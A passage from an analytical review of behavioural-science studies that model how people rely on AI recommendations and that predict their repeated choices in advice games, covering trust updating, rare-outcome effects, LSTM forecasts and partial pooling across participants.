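The best model uses the last rule and then distorts the combined probability by raising its odds to another power, *k*. A logit rule turns the resulting payoffs into a probability of accepting. The model then raises this probability if the person agrees with the AI and lowers it if she disagrees, with a larger change when she is more confident. In the example, if γ times *k* is 0.5, she believes the AI is right with probability 0.62. With the high penalty and a logit sensitivity of 1, she accepts with probability 0.67. She disagrees with 60% confidence, so the last step might multiply her odds of accepting by exp(−5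 × (0.6 − 0.5)), which would lower the probability to 0.56.

The person's opinion thus enters the model twice, and including it improved the predictions. In five-fold cross-validation, the best model matched the logistic regression and its performance varied less. The psychological theory also offered an interpretation of the choices. Wang and colleagues split the data by participant, so each test used new people but the same AI, payoffs and pool of loans as in training.

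The best model has five parameters, but its predictions depend on only three quantities, because γ and *k* matter only through their product and the two parameters of the final adjustment matter only through their sum. Wang and colleagues estimated *k* at about 2.0 with the low penalty and 0.6 with the high one, and concluded that the stakes change how people distort probabilities. But *k* can double without affecting any prediction if γ halves, so its value alone can't support this conclusion. Wang and colleagues also found that people facing higher stakes trust the AI less and their own judgment more. This finding is less affected by the problem because it uses all the parameters together.

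The model also lacks the answers that Guo and colleagues' definition requires, because Wang and colleagues never asked these workers for their own opinions. They instead used predictions from a neural network trained on the unaided answers of 211 other people. The network matched the average person's answer on 78% of loans in cross-validation. The model therefore assigns the same opinion to everyone who saw the same loan, so it can't distinguish a person who was persuaded from one who already agreed.

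### AI advice as a change in weights

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, started with how people judge a case without help. Online workers each looked at 30 patient profiles with six features, such as age and blood glucose, and decided whether each patient had diabetes. Of these workers, 53 worked alone, 50 saw the AI's answer and confidence from the start, and 53 gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The other 46 saw only the two features that most influenced the AI's answer, not the answer itself. The AI was 87% accurate.

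In the model, a person gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and passes the sum through a logistic function to get a probability of diabetes. The unaided group's answers provide a distribution of plausible weights, which predicted 67% of unaided decisions correctly. The AI's advice then changes the weights:

new weights = old weights ± c · δ

The sign is plus if the AI's answer is "diabetes" and minus if it isn't, *c* is the AI's confidence, and δ contains one number for each feature. Suppose a patient's values on two features are 0.6 and 0.5, and a person gives them weights of 1 and −2. The sum is −0.4, so she puts the probability of diabetes at 40% and answers no. If the AI answers "diabetes" with 80% confidence and δ is 1 for both features, the weights become 1.8 and −1.2. The sum is now 0.48, so she raises the probability to 62% and answers yes.

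When a person answers first, the model discards any weights that conflict with her answer. It then uses a different δ depending on whether the AI agrees with her. When she sees only the important features, the model takes a weighted average of two judgments, one based on those features alone and one based on the remaining features, and estimates the weight given to the first.

Li and colleagues require all the numbers in δ to have the same sign, and no feature value is negative, so the advice always pushes a given person towards the AI's answer, or always away from it if she distrusts the AI. A person who kept her old weights and leaned towards the AI by an amount that varied with the patient would make the same choices, so a good fit is weak evidence that people reconsider how important each feature is.

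The table gives each model's log loss and accuracy on the test data. "Utility model" is Wang and colleagues' approach, which applies only when the AI's answer appears immediately.

| Model | AI's answer shown at once | AI's answer shown after the person's own | Important features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.522, 75.3% | 0.446, 80.9% | 0.549, 72.8% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.533, 76.8% | 0.472, 81.2% | 0.617, 71.1% |
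| Small neural network | 0.656, 75.3% | 0.554, 77.7% | 0.606, 68.6% |
| Support vector machine | 0.530, 75.4% | 0.461, 79.1% | 0.603, 72.1% |
| Utility model | 0.573, 73.9% | none | none |
| Changed weights (Li and colleagues) | 0.435, 80.0% | 0.413, 82.5% | 0.563, 71.5% |

The new model did best in the two groups that saw the AI's answer, although its lead in accuracy was only 1.3 points in the group that answered first. In the group that saw only the important features, logistic regression was slightly better on both measures.

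Li and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same people. They randomly assigned half of each person's trials to training and the other half to testing, so a model could use someone's last trial to predict their first. The split also favours their model, because the standard methods had to learn each person's habits from about 15 trials. The new model started from an estimate of how people in general judge these patients and had only to estimate how the AI affected each person. Its advantage grew with fewer training trials. A logistic regression that also started from a population average would have been a stronger competitor. The comparison also leaves out simple rules, such as predicting that everyone gives the AI's answer or keeps their own first answer.

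Every standard method was more accurate when its inputs included the person's first answer. For logistic regression, accuracy was 75.3% without it and 80.9% with it. The two figures come from different people, and giving a first answer may itself have made people's final answers more predictable, but the difference is larger than most of the gaps between models.

### Reliance after the AI succeeds or fails

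Neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues told people during the main trials whether the AI had been right, so their models can't predict how a person will respond to the next recommendation after learning that the AI was wrong. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a newer experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also omits feedback and leaves it to future studies.

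One way to model the effect of experience is to assume a hidden level of trust. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a person supervises a robot, and her trust is either high or low. Her experience on each trial can move her between the two states, and her current state affects how likely she is to rely on the robot. Suppose she relies on it with probability 0.9 when trust is high and 0.4 when it is low. If the probability of high trust is 0.8, the predicted probability of reliance is 0.80. If a failure lowers the probability of high trust to 0.5, the prediction drops to 0.65. If she then overrides the robot, updating on that choice with Bayes's rule lowers the probability of high trust to 0.14.

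Researchers can also ask people how much they trust the AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people give their own answer, revise it after seeing the AI's, learn which answers were right and then rate their trust from 0 to 10. This procedure records the first and revised answers, which are needed to measure reliance, and the feedback that may change it. But people may not have a definite level of trust until they are asked to rate it. *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (2025) contrasts quantum-like models, which allow for this, with the standard assumption that people hold a definite opinion of the AI at every moment. It identifies variation between people, and within the same person over time, as a main difficulty for the quantum-like approach.

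*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Each person completed ten trials of each task, so the experiment had 7,200 trials. On every trial, the person saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct and reported how likely they thought the AI was to be correct in future.

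The researchers compared these reports with a Bayesian benchmark. Under this benchmark, a person who starts at 70%, with a prior as strong as ten earlier observations, should move to 73% after a success and 64% after a failure. On average, reports moved only about half as far as the benchmark, but this average combines the 67.3% of reports that didn't change with others that moved about 95% as far as the benchmark. The 95% figure doesn't show that the people who changed their reports are good Bayesians, because it leaves out the weakest responses. Some people may also have changed their beliefs slightly without bothering to move a slider by two points.

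People were more likely to change their reported estimate of the AI's accuracy when the outcome was further from what they had expected. Some people never changed their estimate in 30 trials, and it remained about 30 percentage points from the AI's actual accuracy. The others began with errors of about the same size and reduced them to 21 points.

Biswas and colleagues also fitted 18 models to each person's reports in each task. In their main comparison, a model in which the report never changes was selected most often, for 36% of the 656 series they could classify. A model in which the report responds differently to the AI's successes and failures was second, at 26%. But ten trials are too few to identify a person's model with much confidence. When they simulated data from a known model and refitted the models, they recovered the no-change model 60% of the time, the success-and-failure model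 40%, and several others at most 16%.

The researchers compared the models on the same reports they used to fit them and did not test them on held-out people. The models also cover only what people said about the AI, not whether they decided to use it. Anyone who extends this work to prediction will need to beat two constant baselines. For the reports, the baseline is always predicting "no change", which is right about two thirds of the time. For whether people use the AI, it is always predicting the most common choice.

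## What earlier trials reveal about the next choice

By the eighth trial of a session, a decision maker has seen seven messages, made seven choices and learned seven outcomes. A forecaster has to summarise this history in a form that a model can use. Some models reduce it to a single number, while others keep dozens of numbers and learn from data how to revise them.

### Ways to represent a history

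A *trust value* is a running estimate of how reliable the adviser is. After each trial, the model compares the outcome with the current value. The difference is the *prediction error*, and the value moves by a fixed fraction of it, α:

new trust = old trust + α · (outcome − old trust)

This is the exponential smoothing that Azaria and colleagues tried for travel times, but here it tracks trust in the adviser instead of travel time on a road. Suppose trust starts at 0.50, α is 0.4, and an outcome counts as 1 if the hotel turns out well and 0 if it doesn't.

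| Trial | Outcome | Trust before | Prediction error | Change | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good (1) | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Good (1) | 0.70 | +0.30 | +0.12 | 0.82 |
| 3 | Bad (0) | 0.82 | −0.82 | −0.33 | 0.49 |
| 4 | Good (1) | 0.49 | +0.51 | +0.20 | 0.70 |

One bad hotel undoes the gains from two good ones, because the person had come to expect good ones. More recent outcomes also affect trust more. The latest outcome has a weight of 0.4, and the ones before it, from newest to oldest, have weights of 0.24, 0.144 and 0.086. Three good hotels and one bad one would therefore leave trust at 0.85 if the bad hotel came first and at 0.54 if it came last.

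The fraction α may not be constant. *A New Explanation for the Frog-in-the-Pan Phenomenon* reports that learning rates were 0.165 higher when the value people were estimating changed suddenly than when it changed gradually, and rose by 0.536 once the prediction error passed a threshold. If α doubled to 0.8 for the third trial in the table, trust would drop to 0.16 instead of 0.49.

A modeller also has to decide what counts as a good outcome. A disappointing hotel after a lukewarm review is no reason to distrust the adviser. One rule that Shapira and colleagues wrote for simulated decision makers therefore compares the score each review seems to imply with the hotel's actual average. The simulated person accepts only if the two agreed in the last *K* trials, where *K* varies from person to person.

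*Recency weighting* keeps several facts about each trial and gives later trials more weight. The simplest model that Apel and colleagues fitted to the hotel game, a support vector machine, does this with eight facts about behaviour, such as whether the person accepted and whether she lost points. The latest trial has a weight of 0.8, the one before it 0.64, and so on. After nine trials, the first counts 17% as much as the last. The published formula divides the weighted sum by the number of trials instead of the sum of the weights, so the value for someone who has accepted every hotel falls from 0.80 after one trial to 0.38 after nine. The model may therefore fail to identify her as someone who always accepts.

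A third approach assumes that people choose the option that paid best in similar past situations. Hochman and Erev (2013) propose this in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, and their model fitted best when "similar" meant that the last four outcomes were the same. For a simpler example, suppose a person compares only the last two outcomes, and eight hotels turn out good, bad, good, good, bad, good, good and bad. The last two outcomes, good then bad, have occurred in that order twice before, and a good hotel followed both times, so the person accepts the ninth hotel. The trust value, however, falls from 0.81 to 0.49 after the eighth hotel, which makes acceptance less likely.

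Ten trials provide little data for such a memory. Four outcomes can form 16 patterns of good and bad, but before the tenth trial, only five trials (the fifth through the ninth) have followed at least four outcomes.

A *recurrent network* reads the trials in order and keeps a list of numbers, which it revises after each one. In the type that most of these studies use, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, each number *c* changes like this:

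new c = f · old c + i · g

Here *g* is a value computed from the latest trial, *f* sets how much of the old number to keep, and *i* sets how much of *g* to add. If *f* is 0.6, *i* is 0.4 and *g* is the outcome, the result is the trust value in the table. But the network recomputes *f* and *i* on every trial, so it can learn to react more strongly to surprises or to ignore a bad hotel after a lukewarm review. This flexibility requires a lot of data. The smallest LSTM that Apel and colleagues tried keeps 50 numbers and has about 20,000 parameters, and they had 4,080 choices to fit and tune it.

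### Surprises and rare events

People's choices respond to outcomes less regularly than a trust value, which always rises after a good outcome and falls after a bad one. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave each of 110 people one of four tasks, in which they chose between the same two options 100 times. Participants didn't know the payoffs in advance, but after each choice they saw what both options had paid. In two of the tasks, one option always paid 0 and the other was a gamble. The gamble paid +1 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise in one task, and −1 nine times in ten and +10 otherwise in the other.

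People took the first gamble 71% of the time, even though it loses 0.1 points on average, and took the second only 28% of the time, even though it gains 0.1. They behaved as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was. The table shows how often they switched to the other option on the next trial.

| Gamble | Last choice | Switched after the common outcome | Switched after the rare outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
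| Usually +1, rarely −10 | Gamble | 22% | 33% |
| Usually +1, rarely −10 | Safe option | 48% | 58% |
| Usually −1, rarely +10 | Gamble | 48% | 67% |
| Usually −1, rarely +10 | Safe option | 15% | 31% |

The first and last rows fit any model in which people move towards whatever has just produced a good outcome, but the middle rows don't. People became more likely to take the first gamble just after it would have lost them 10 points, and more likely to abandon the second just after it had earned them 10. Nevo and Erev described this effect in 2012 and called it *surprise triggers change*, meaning that a surprising outcome makes people switch even if it rewarded their choice. With about 27 people per task, each middle row is based on only about 80 rare outcomes. The 10-point difference in the second row could therefore be chance, though the 19-point difference in the third is harder to attribute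 to chance.

People also differ in how strongly they react to an unusually low payoff. In *Influence of surprise on reinforcement learning in younger and older adults*, such a payoff made older adults choose the option that had produced it 17.6 percentage points less often. The drop among younger adults was 6.6 points and not statistically significant. A model that assumes everyone reacts equally would therefore mispredict both groups.

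The influence of a rare outcome also changes over later trials, in a pattern known as the *wavy recency effect*. In both of Horowitz and Plonsky's gambles, the rare outcome had the least influence on people's choices three trials after it happened, and then its influence grew again. In earlier studies, this influence usually peaked after 12 to 15 trials before fading. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev first described the pattern in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (2015). A University of Basel summary of their paper lists several kinds of experiment that show it, including some in which people saw only the payoff of the option they had chosen.

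They attribute the wave to people's search for patterns. Suppose someone judges the first gamble by similar past cases. If she can recall three, the chance that none includes the loss of 10 points is 73% (0.9³), so the gamble looks good. If she can recall ten, the chance is 35%. Just after a rare loss, few earlier moments look similar, so her sample is small and probably contains no other loss. Once the loss is no longer among the recent outcomes she is comparing, many more moments look similar, so her sample grows and she becomes more cautious.

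Models based on weighted averages instead attribute the same mistakes to relying too heavily on the latest outcomes. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* finds that models in which people sample past experiences predict both overall choice rates and individual decisions better than weighted-average models do. Strong reliance on the latest outcome also conflicts with *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, which finds that good outcomes make an option more popular in the long run but can make people less likely to choose the best option on the next trial.

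The language models that Horowitz and Plonsky tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, showed neither the surprise-triggers-change effect nor the wave. Their overall choice rates were fairly close to people's because they also neglected rare outcomes. But they picked whichever option had just paid more 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and on how it received the history, compared with 67% for people. Both are inexpensive models from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. The result still matters to forecasters, because a model can roughly match people's average choice rate while responding to history quite differently.

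None of these gambles involved an adviser. In an advice game, a surprise can also change what the person thinks of the adviser, and a ten-trial session ends before the delayed peak. In the app version of the hotel game, the peak could fall in a later session, because people who faced the first set of programmed advisers played a median of about 35 sessions.

### The first hotel experiment

Apel and colleagues recruited 3,548 online workers to produce their training data and ended up with 408 pairs. About a third of the recruits failed a first attention check that asked them to type a particular word. Others left, or had a partner who failed or left, so only 1,116 people could start. (The paper's percentages for these stages would leave about 1,590.) Of the 558 pairs they formed, 63 broke up when someone quit and four missed nearly all the deadlines. At the end, each decision maker had to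 pick out which two of four reviews her adviser had sent. Another 16% of them failed or skipped this second check.

The test data came from 1,504 new recruits, who produced 101 pairs and saw ten new hotels. Those pairs contain 13% of the people recruited for the test, and the other final sample contains 23% of its recruits. The second check removed decision makers who had not read the reviews or could not remember them, so review text probably predicts choices better in this sample than it would among ordinary customers, many of whom skim.

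The 408 decision makers accepted 7.18 hotels out of ten on average. The standard deviation was 1.52, and 95.3% of them accepted at least five. This spread is barely wider than chance would produce. If everyone accepted each hotel independently with a probability of 0.718, the standard deviation would be

√(10 × 0.718 × 0.282) = 1.42

The difference between 1.42 and 1.52 implies that people's underlying acceptance rates have a standard deviation of only about 6 percentage points, or somewhat more if some hotels were more tempting than others. There is therefore little difference between habitual accepters and sceptics for a model to detect after a few trials.

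The reviews had a more visible effect. Decision makers accepted more often when the review they read had a higher score, even though they never saw the scores. In a separate condition, 60 pairs played with only the scores. Compared with decision makers who read reviews, those who saw scores accepted hotels scoring below 8 more often (p = 0.007) and hotels scoring above 8 less often (p = 0.027). Text seems to have helped people tell good hotels from bad ones better than a single number did.

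People were more likely to accept a hotel if they had accepted the previous one. This could be habit, or it could be that some people accept more often than others. The higher the last drawn score, the less likely people were to accept the next hotel, which is the opposite of what a trust value predicts. Apel and colleagues suggest that people who had lost points wanted to win them back. People may also have expected good and bad draws to alternate. In either case, a forecaster who assumed that a low score always lowers acceptance would adjust in the wrong direction.

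Acceptance fell slightly over the ten trials. Advisers exaggerated more in the later trials, but decision makers may also have become better at reading the reviews.

### How well the networks predicted

Apel and colleagues fitted each type of model six times, each time training on 340 of the 408 sessions and tuning on the other 68, and averaged the six test scores. The models predicted all the remaining choices in a session at once. They received the review, the choice and the drawn score for each known trial, but only the review for each remaining trial. The researchers described each review using 42 hand-designed features, such as whether it criticised the room.

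| Predictor | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1 on "accept" | F1 on "stay home" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best LSTM with text and behaviour | 76.9% | 70.5% | 84.2% | 56.7% |
| Always "accept" | 73.3% | 42.3% | 84.6% | 0% |
| Random guesses in the training proportions | 59.8% | 50.0% | 72.1% | 27.8% |

The LSTM's lead in accuracy was 3.6 percentage points. It was statistically significant for five of the six fitted versions, but the significance test treats the 5,555 predictions as independent even though they come from only 101 people.

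The network's gain comes entirely from refusals, because the constant prediction does slightly better on "accept". The accuracy and F1 scores imply that the network found about 57% of the refusals and that about 57% of its "stay home" predictions were right. That is far better than random guessing, but an adviser who acted on every predicted refusal would be wrong about 43% of the time.

The result also depended on the hand-designed text features. When the same LSTM used features from the pretrained language model BERT instead, its accuracy fell to 62.6%, well below the constant.

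In predicting the share of remaining hotels that a person would accept, the network with the smallest error did no better than predicting the average for everyone. Both had a root mean squared error of 24.6 percentage points. Some of these shares cover only one or two trials, so they are very noisy. If everyone accepted independently with a probability of 0.733, even the correct forecast of 73.3% would have an error of 23.9 points on this test. A forecaster who ignored the reviews could hardly do better than the constant average, but using them well should have reduced the error, since some reviews attract more acceptances than others.

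The binned score sorts the rates into four bands so that unusual cases count as much as common ones. The best network on this score reached 48.3%, compared with 13.2% for the constant average. It predicted each choice separately and then averaged its predictions, but its error was 26.6 points, worse than the constant's. A different network, the one that tied on error, had a binned score of 34.5%.

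Apel and colleagues interpret the binned result as evidence that their models can recognise people who deviate from the average. However, the constant is a weak baseline here because it puts everyone in the same band. Random guessing scored 32.4%. A person's band is also weaker evidence about that person than it seems. With one trial left, the acceptance rate can only be 0% or 100%, so anyone who declines the tenth hotel lands in the lowest band, even after accepting the first nine. If everyone had the same acceptance probability of 0.733, about two thirds of the cases in that band would be single refusals on trial ten. The network's advantage therefore probably comes more from identifying reviews that put people off than from identifying unusual people.

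### Why the text alone did as well

Apel and colleagues also trained the networks on the reviews alone, without the earlier choices and outcomes. The table compares the two versions and includes the Transformer, a network that relates all the trials to one another instead of processing them in order.

| Network | Text only: accuracy, macro-F1 | Text and behaviour: accuracy, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
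| LSTM, trained on choices and rates | 78.8%, 72.0% | 76.9%, 70.5% |
| LSTM, trained on choices | 77.6%, 71.2% | 76.5%, 70.0% |
| Transformer, trained on choices and rates | 75.6%, 64.2% | 76.2%, 65.5% |
| Transformer, trained on choices | 75.5%, 57.7% | 75.3%, 60.1% |

Both LSTMs did better without the person's past behaviour as an input, so the most accurate network did not use it. With 101 test sessions, differences of one or two points could be chance. But if past behaviour were very informative on this task, adding it should have produced a clear gain.

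The text-only networks still received the reviews from earlier trials, which showed whether an adviser had sent only praise. They did not receive the person's reactions or the outcomes that would have shown that the praise was exaggerated.

The task itself probably explains much of this. The model forecasts every remaining choice in a session after zero to nine known trials, which comes to 55 forecasts. Only ten of them concern the very next trial, and nine more have no history at all. On average, the predicted choice comes four trials after the last known one. If people did follow the trust value from the start of this section, the last known outcome would have a weight of 0.086 four trials ahead, while the three unknown outcomes in between would have a combined weight of 0.784. Even a perfect model of trust would therefore lack most of the information that determines it. By contrast, the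 review for the trial being predicted is always available.

The scoring adds to the problem because it counts trial 10 ten times and trial 1 once. The last five trials supply 40 of the 55 forecasts, or 73%, and the model makes nine of its ten forecasts for trial 10 without access to the outcome of trial 9.

This weighting can change a comparison by more than the network's lead. A model that is right on 80% of the first five trials and 70% of the last five is 75% accurate if each trial counts equally, but it scores 72.7% under this weighting. A model with the two figures reversed would score 77.3%.

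The networks' accuracy also showed no strong relation to the number of earlier trials they were given. But the constant forecast became somewhat less accurate as that number grew, so the networks' lead may have widened a little. The set of trials being forecast also shrank as the history grew, from all ten to only the last. The lack of a strong relation is therefore only weak evidence that history is useless.

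Overfitting may also contribute, because eight extra facts per trial give a network with 20,000 parameters more chances to learn accidental patterns from 340 sessions. The behaviour did contain some information. Adding it to the LSTM that predicted acceptance rates directly lowered the error by about two points, from 26.6, matching the constant. A summary of how often someone has accepted so far helps predict her average, even when it doesn't help identify which hotels she will refuse.

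### Where history helps more

In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the version with programmed advisers, arguing that history plays a crucial role. They trained the prediction model on different sets of data, mostly choices that language models had made in the decision maker's role. An LSTM predicted 79.1% of human choices when trained on artificial players that could react to earlier trials, compared with 76.6% when trained on ones that judged only the tone of the current review.

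The researchers then compared five language models with people. The more closely a language model matched people in how its choices depended on the last two trials, the better its data worked for training. However, models that responded to the review's score more like people did tended to produce data that led to worse predictions. These correlations rest on only five models, which also differ in many other respects. In a further experiment, the researchers let a language model see only the last one or two trials while it produced the data, and the LSTM trained on those data was less accurate.

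This is only indirect evidence of how much a person's history helps prediction, because the researchers changed how the training data was produced but didn't remove earlier choices and outcomes from the predicting model's inputs. The earlier paper by Shapira and colleagues allows a rougher comparison on human data, in a test with new advisers. Predicting the majority response to each review, with no history, was 77.4% accurate. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, reached 81.8% using the review's features and a short summary of the session, such as the previous choice, the quality of the previous hotel and the points so far. An LSTM given the whole sequence reached 82.6%. Part of XGBoost's gain may come from other inputs, including the person's reaction time. The LSTM's further gain is small, which suggests that the latest trial and a few running totals contain most of the useful history.

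The two lines of work differ in several ways that affect the value of history.

| | Apel and colleagues | Shapira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | All remaining trials at once | The next trial |
| Outcomes it knows | Those before the cut | All earlier ones in the session |
| What the person learns after a trial | One score drawn at random | Whether she was right about the hotel |
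| Adviser | A different person in each session | One of six fixed programs |
| Human training data | 408 people, one session each | Up to 210 people, several sessions each |
| Scoring | Trial *t* counts *t* times | Average over people and advisers |

The third row may matter as much as the first. Suppose an adviser sends a glowing review, and the decision maker thinks the hotel is equally likely to be the one averaging 8.11 or the one averaging 7.44. In the two-person version, a draw below 8 happens three times in seven with the first hotel and four times in seven with the second. Seeing such a draw therefore raises her probability that it was the worse hotel from 50% to only 57%, and she learns almost nothing about the adviser's honesty. In the programmed version, she can tell for certain from her points whether the hotel was good. A single trial can therefore reveal that a review was misleading,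 which gives her a good reason to take that trial into account in her next choice.

How much earlier trials help prediction also depends on the adviser's strategy. One of the six adviser programs sends the best review for a good hotel and the worst review for a bad one. For this honest adviser, Shapira and colleagues predicted choices best with the training data based on tone alone. Once people trust such an adviser, they only need to judge whether the review is positive, and earlier trials add nothing. For most of the other programs, the data from players who could react to history worked better.

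Raifer and colleagues' LSTM predicted choices in the two-person game one trial ahead with 82.4% accuracy, which fits this account. But the network also received the hotel and review scores, which the decision maker never saw, so more recent history may not explain all of the improvement over 76.9%. A cleaner test would use the same network and data set to predict both the next trial and the whole remaining session, each with and without the earlier choices and outcomes, and would count every trial once.

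## Learning across participants: the average person and the individual

One session contains too few choices to reveal much about the person who made them, but other people's sessions can help a forecaster interpret it. She can fit one model to everybody's choices (*complete pooling*) or a separate model to each person's (*no pooling*). *Partial pooling* is a compromise that gives each person their own estimate but pulls it towards the group average, more strongly when that person has supplied little data.

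### Ten trials per person

Suppose people's acceptance rates average 70%, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points (a beta distribution with parameters 7 and 3), and nobody's rate changes over time. The forecaster sees ten choices by each person. If someone has accepted *k* of *n* hotels, partial pooling estimates her rate as

(k + s · m) / (n + s)

Here *m* is the group average, 0.70, and *s* is the number of trials the average counts for. In this population the best value of *s* is 10, so after ten trials the person's own record and the group average have equal weight.

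| Method | Estimate after 3 of 10 | After 7 of 10 | After 10 of 10 | Typical error (RMSE) of the estimate | Log loss on the next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all | 70% | 70% | 70% | 13.8 points | 0.611 |
| One model for each | 30% | 70% | 100% | 13.8 points | infinite |
| Partial pooling | 50% | 70% | 85% | 9.8 points | 0.588 |

The separate models overfit. Their log loss on the ten choices used to fit them is 0.51, lower than the 0.56 that a forecaster who knew everyone's true rate could expect on new choices. About 9% of people accept all ten hotels, and the separate models assign them zero probability of ever declining. These people decline about 15% of later hotels, and a single such refusal makes the log loss infinite. The single model underfits, giving someone who accepted three hotels out of ten a 0.70 probability of accepting the next one, although people with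 that record accept only about half the time.

Partial pooling improves the predicted probabilities but barely changes accuracy. Always predicting "accept" is right 70.0% of the time, partial pooling is right 70.2% of the time, and a forecaster who knew everyone's true acceptance rate would reach only 71.3%, because few people decline more often than they accept. The probabilities improve on average, but not for every person. For example, someone whose true rate is 95% will typically get an estimate of about 83% after ten trials.

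The value of *s* comes from the data, and it is smaller when people's records differ more than chance would predict. In the first hotel experiment, the records hardly differed beyond chance, and *s* is about 63. Someone who accepted all ten hotels would then get an estimate of only 76%, which helps explain why the networks of Apel and colleagues failed to beat the average rate.

### Averages that describe nobody

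In a hypothetical group of ten people who play ten trials with an honest adviser, each person declines every hotel until something convinces her, and then accepts every one. The first person is convinced from the start, the second from trial two, and so on. The group's average acceptance rate climbs steadily from 10% to 100%, as it would if each person learned gradually, but each person switches at most once, from always declining to always accepting. On trial five, a forecast of 50% matches the group average but doesn't describe any individual, because five people accept and the other five decline.

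A mixture of types can also look like learning when nobody is learning. If half the population accepts 90% of hotels and the other half 50%, regardless of what happened before, the group as a whole accepts 57% of the time after a refusal, 76% after one acceptance and 84% after three in a row. In a pooled model, each acceptance would appear to make the next more likely, as if trust were growing. The model's forecasts can still be good, because a run of acceptances is evidence that the person belongs to the more willing half. But the model would mislead an adviser, who might send a few easy cases first to build trust, even though this would have no effect on later acceptance.

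Partial pooling also works poorly when people fall into distinct types. If half the population accepts 95% of hotels and half accepts 45%, someone who has accepted nine out of ten almost certainly belongs to the first half, and the right estimate of her acceptance rate is 94%. The formula above, with *s* adjusted to this population, gives 86% because it pulls her estimate towards the population average of 70%, which fits neither group.

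Drop-out can also produce a learning curve. Suppose half the participants accept 90% of hotels, the other half accept 50%, and a fifth of those remaining in the second group quit after each session. The acceptance rate among those still playing then rises from 70% in the first session to 78% in the fifth and 85% in the tenth, even though no individual changes. In the app version of the hotel game, drop-out could hide learning. People moved on from an adviser once they had scored enough points, so the later sessions with that adviser come only from people who kept falling short. Comparing each person with her own earlier sessions avoids the problem, but doesn't show how those who left would have behaved.

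### Differences between people depend on the situation

*Human Behavior Models for Virtual Agents in Repeated Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Yin and Sun, 2015) fitted models both to the average person and to individuals. Yin and Sun had 800 online workers choose an electricity tariff for each of 24 simulated months, without an adviser. One tariff always charged 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. The others charged 20 cents by day and 30 by night, or the reverse. After each choice, the workers saw their day and night electricity usage, so they could work out what every tariff would have cost. Yin and Sun randomly divided the workers into eight groups of 100, which differed in the gap between day and night usage, in how much usage varied from month to month, and in whether the screen preselected last month's tariff.

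Each model combined a rule for forecasting usage with a rule for choosing a tariff. In five-fold cross-validation, with the data split by person, the rule Yin and Sun call the Double Hurdle was the most successful choice rule in all eight groups. With probability π, the person repeats her last choice without thinking. Otherwise, she makes a logit choice among all three tariffs. Suppose she expects to use 100 kilowatt-hours by day and 60 by night, so the tariffs would cost $38, $40 and $42. If she is now on the $40 flat rate, π is 0.4 and her logit sensitivity is 1 per dollar, she stays with probability 0.47 and switches to the cheapest tariff with probability 0.52.

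The best forecasting rule was usually exponential smoothing, with a learning rate between 0.86 and 0.99. The average person therefore behaved almost as if next month would be like the last one. The estimates of π ranged from about 0.25 to 0.50, even when nothing was preselected on the screen.

A π of 0.4 could mean that everyone repeats their last choice without reconsidering 40% of the time, or that some people never switch and the others reconsider every month. The individual fits somewhat support the first reading, because the Double Hurdle was the best choice rule for more people than any other. Exponential smoothing also fitted most individuals best, but Bayesian forecasting fitted better for 11% to 35% of individuals, depending on the environment.

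To measure how much people differed, Yin and Sun calculated the entropy of the shares that each forecasting rule fitted best:

H = −Σ p · ln(p)

With three rules, *H* is 0 if the same rule fits everyone best and 1.10 if each rule fits a third of the people best. The table also shows how often a month's usage would reverse the usual order of day and night, which follows from the distributions they used.

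| Gap between day and night usage | Monthly variation | Months with the order reversed | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | 24% | 0.59 |
| Large | Large | 17% | 0.43 |
| Small | Small | 8% | 0.66 |
| Large | Small | 0.2% | 0.94 |

Yin and Sun conclude that people differ more when the environment is clearer, because some then use the whole record sensibly while others look only at the last month. The lowest entropy, however, is not in the noisiest environment. The high figure in the last row may also be partly due to chance. When the order almost never reverses, last month's usage and the average of all months favour the same tariff, so the forecasting rules make very similar predictions and chance may decide which of them fits a person best. Chance alone would push the entropy towards 1.10. Yin and Sun judged the individual models by their fit to each person's 24 choices and describe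 no test on held-out choices, which might have shown whether the differences between people were real.

### Many people with little data each

Even with only a few trials per person, a modeller can use data from many people to learn how they differ, and then work out where each person falls within those differences. Chatterjee and Shenoy (2020), in *Model-agnostic fits for understanding information seeking patterns in humans*, tried this on data from a phone game. Four cards worth 1 to 10 lay face down in two rows, and the player had to say which row had the larger product. At each stage, she could guess or turn over another card for a rising points penalty. A correct guess earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 60. A second version asked for the smaller product. The first version had 13,915 players, of whom 3,230 had also played the second.

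Chatterjee and Shenoy trained one neural network on all participants and gave each person two numbers, which they fitted together with the network. The network learns from everyone's data how choices depend on the cards and how this dependence varies with the two numbers. This is a form of partial pooling, because each person's own trials only have to determine their two numbers. The researchers trained on 60% of each person's trials (six to seven per version) and tested on the rest.

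For the people who had played both versions, the model's simulated number of moves correlated at 0.80 with the actual number on the held-out trials. Correlations for accuracy and total score were lower. A network without the personal numbers reached only 0.025, but it is a very weak baseline because it receives no information about who is playing. A better baseline would have been each player's average number of moves in the training trials, pulled towards the group average. This forecast might also do well if some people habitually turn over more cards than others.

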